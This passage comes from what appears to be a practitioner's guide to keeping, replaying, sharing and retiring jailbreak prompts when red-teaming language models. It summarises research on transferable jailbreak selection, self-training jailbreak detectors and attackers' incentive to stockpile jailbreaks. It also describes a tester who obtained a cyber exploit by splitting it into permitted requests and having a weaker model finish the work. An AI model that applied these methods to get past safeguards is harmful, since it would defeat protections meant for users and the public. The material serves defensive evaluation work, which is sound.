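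The decline disappeared with the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, where Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% and Fable 5 scored 99.54%. A team that recorded only the model's name could get either result and not know why. Fable 5.1 was also about as robust as Fable 5 against the automated attacker, but that test covered help with cyberattacks and ran with the production safeguards switched on, so neither test could have replaced the other.

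### Sets that a team can renew

A team can keep its collection useful for longer by choosing prompts that have worked against several models. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They ran existing attack methods on four small open models to produce a large pool of prompts, ranked the prompts by how many of the four models each one worked against, and kept the top 500.

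On ten other models, the selected single-turn prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average. A random 500 from the same pool succeeded 53.1% of the time, so selection alone made a large difference. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the version that Mitra tested, the selected prompts succeeded 97.4% of the time, and the rate was still 96.8% when the researchers left the Gemma family out of the selection.

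That differs sharply from the 4.5% to 6.7% in Mitra's replays, partly because Mitra's archives included many attacks that had never worked, while Zhang and colleagues kept only the strongest of a large pool. The attack methods and judges also differed, and nobody has separated these effects. A team with good records can still apply the lesson by counting how many past releases and other developers' models each prompt has worked against.

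A prompt that works on every model can't distinguish between them, so the strongest prompts aren't the best ones for comparing models. Zhang and colleagues measured how well a set of prompts separates models by the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals for the success rate did not overlap. This share was 71.1% for the strongest prompts. When they instead took the best prompts for each harmful request in turn, the share rose to 84.4% and the average success rate fell to 73.3%.

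To test whether the prompt set could be replaced, researchers built a new one that shared no prompts with the original. Across ten models, the two sets differed on which model was safer in only four of the 45 possible pairs. Teams could therefore replace a set that had leaked into training data and still get similar rankings.

However, the replacement came from the same attack methods and the same four models, so it changed the wording more than the tactics. The prompts also succeeded only 7.0% of the time against a version of Llama 3 specially trained against harmful output. Today's commercial models may resemble that version more than they resemble the four models used for selection. Zhang and colleagues say the method doesn't replace red-teaming.

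### Old prompts as training data

A prompt that is no longer useful for testing the model may still help to train a filter. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime* with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. The harmless requests came from real conversations with chatbots. The researchers simulated most of the jailbreak traffic by drawing ten wrappers a day from a set of 76 found in archived copies of a jailbreak-sharing site, favouring those with many votes or fast-rising vote counts. They added about 900 jailbreaks that people had posted online.

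One study trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks, using human labels for the first month only. One copy was left unchanged. A second labelled each week's prompts itself and was retrained on them together with all its earlier data. For comparison, a third was retrained every week on correct labels.

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed, at 1% false alarms | Jailbreaks missed, at 0.1% false alarms |
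|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

By the last month, the unchanged detector missed 5.5% of jailbreaks at the stricter setting, while the self-trained one still missed only 0.3%. Self-training worked because new jailbreaks were similar enough to older ones that the detector could label them correctly before training on them.

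With one week of human labels to start from instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate, slightly more than one that never retrained. A detector that retrained each week on only the half of the data it was least sure about missed 2.2%, compared with 0.2% for one that used all the data. A team that prunes its prompts for replay should therefore keep the full archive for training.

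The self-trained detector caught only 9% and 12% of prompts from two automated attack methods that were missing from its training data. Piet and colleagues used a separate monitor for such cases, which caught 40% and 59% of the same prompts. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the request in the prompt with each of ten known harmful requests in turn, and raises an alarm if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm.

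The simulation probably makes self-training look somewhat better than it would in practice. Half of its draws were based on total votes, so a wrapper that was popular in spring kept being drawn in autumn, and its attackers never tried to evade the detector. The result is still a good reason not to delete prompts just because they have stopped working. If a team trains on part of its collection, dividing the collection by tactic family first keeps near-copies of the training prompts out of the test set.

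### Prompts that nobody has shown yet

A team can collect only the prompts that someone chose to reveal or carelessly exposed. Once a prompt is public, developers tend to fix the weakness it exploits. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* (2026) argues that the strongest prompts may be missing from the collection, because an attacker can gain by saving a jailbreak for a more capable model.

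The essay gives a simple model. A jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so the chance that it still works after a wait of Δ months is 2^(−Δ/h). Meanwhile AI capability doubles every τ months, and each doubling adds one unit to the value of misuse. The expected value of waiting is

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best waiting time of h / ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative. The essay takes τ to be 4.3 months, based on an estimate by the evaluation group METR of how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete doubles. With a half-life of 12 months, the attacker should wait about 13 months. The jailbreak then has a 47% chance of still working but is worth four times as much, so its expected value has nearly doubled. With a half-life under three months, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately.

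Whether to save a jailbreak for the next model therefore depends on its half-life, which nobody has measured. The essay mentions an estimate of about five years for undisclosed software flaws, but a jailbreak has to survive the retraining that produces the more capable model. If it survives 7% of the time, the upper limit for attacks carried over from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, waiting would be worthwhile only if the new model made a working jailbreak more than 14 times as valuable. An attacker with a broad technique, or a prompt that already works on several models, would have much better odds.

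The model also assumes that the attacker uses the jailbreak at a single moment, but someone could use it quietly today and again later. According to the essay, its argument depends on attackers being strategic, and some developers release models vulnerable to well-known jailbreaks, which leaves less reason to hurry or to hide. The essay gives no direct evidence of stockpiling, only the judgement that some well-funded groups are reasonably likely to be doing it.

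Even so, if attackers are holding jailbreaks back, a low success rate for known prompts makes a model look safer than it is, and the error grows with the model's capability. Replaying saved prompts can't correct for this, but a fresh search by skilled people might find some of the withheld jailbreaks.

### Sharing prompts between developers

Developers have begun to share what they find. Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that companies passed reports to competitors, but the *Progress Update* published in February 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that members have shared jailbreak repositories under a 2025 agreement. It doesn't say how many prompts were shared or how many fixes resulted. The Forum also planned to try sharing with AI companies that are not members.

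Outside researchers have a harder time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) explain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons only if the researcher signs a non-disclosure agreement. It is unclear whether those agreements let a researcher warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks requires no such agreement and explicitly allows reports to other affected companies. Other developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes.

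Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, notify every affected developer and set a deadline for publication. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs an organisation that tests models, so both have a stake in the issue, but the legal obstacle they describe is clear from the terms they quote.

A team that receives shared prompts should replay them on its current model before anyone trains on them, because after training the team can no longer learn whether the model had the weakness. Sharing the prompts also makes them less useful to the original team for measuring the recipients' next models. The publication field should list who has received each prompt and when.

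### Where to spend the search time

The effort needed to break a model varies widely. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives rough times from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release. Its team looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. The team needed about ten minutes to find one for the first model, because a public attack they already knew still worked on it, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

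The team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Across the latest models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A tester who spent one hour on each category would have found failures in the other categories but might have reported none for biological misuse.

The search budget for each category should therefore be based on the hardest previous result, and the report should state how many hours people spent. These times come from one expert team in 2025, and Davies calls them a rough measure. Attackers also improve, so a longer time on a newer model understates how much its defences have improved. Greater capability is no reason to search less, because capability scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness in a competition the Institute helped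 run.

Recent testing of Fable 5.1 suggests how much effort a well-defended category can now take. Anthropic reports that one outside firm spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on cyber tasks without finding a universal jailbreak. In four sessions, however, the testers produced a working exploit by splitting the work into requests that the company's policy allows and having a weaker model do the rest. A collection of single prompts can't capture that kind of failure, so the team would need to save the whole sequence of requests, with the responses and the name of the other model.

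### Retiring prompts and planning the next test

Retired prompts should go into an archive, and when to retire one depends on how it is used. A prompt should stop counting toward the robustness score as soon as the developer could have trained on it. It can leave the regular regression set once it and several close paraphrases have failed against two successive releases, with enough tries to detect a one-in-ten success rate. The two-release threshold is a rule of thumb. The last few prompts in a tactic family should stay in the regression set, as should any prompt whose success would be especially dangerous.

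A saved prompt can stay in use as a starting point for search until new searches with its tactic stop finding anything. Even then, the team should try the archive again on each new model generation, because protection against a tactic can weaken. The team can drop saturated tests from the headline results but keep running them in the background.

In the table below, refreshing a prompt means rewriting it with the same tactic, and each replay includes the old model as a control.

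| What changed | To check for old failures | To find starting points | To judge whether a weakness persists | To judge overall robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or system prompt only | Replay the full regression set, with and without the change | Refresh prompts that the filter now blocks | Replay; the answer applies to the whole service | Rerun plain requests, then search afresh for a short time |
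| Light update to the same model | Replay the full regression set | Reuse strong prompts and refresh those that now fail | Replay strong prompts, then try paraphrases of any that fail | Rerun plain requests, then search afresh for a short time |
| New generation | Replay the regression set and the archive; retire prompts that meet the rule | Refresh a few prompts from each tactic family | Replay prompts that have beaten several models, then search afresh with the same tactics | Rerun plain requests, search afresh at length and retire the old score |
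| Another developer's model | Replay shared prompts once to set a baseline | Refresh prompts that have beaten several models | Replay those prompts, but treat failures as weak evidence | Search afresh, with plain requests as a baseline |
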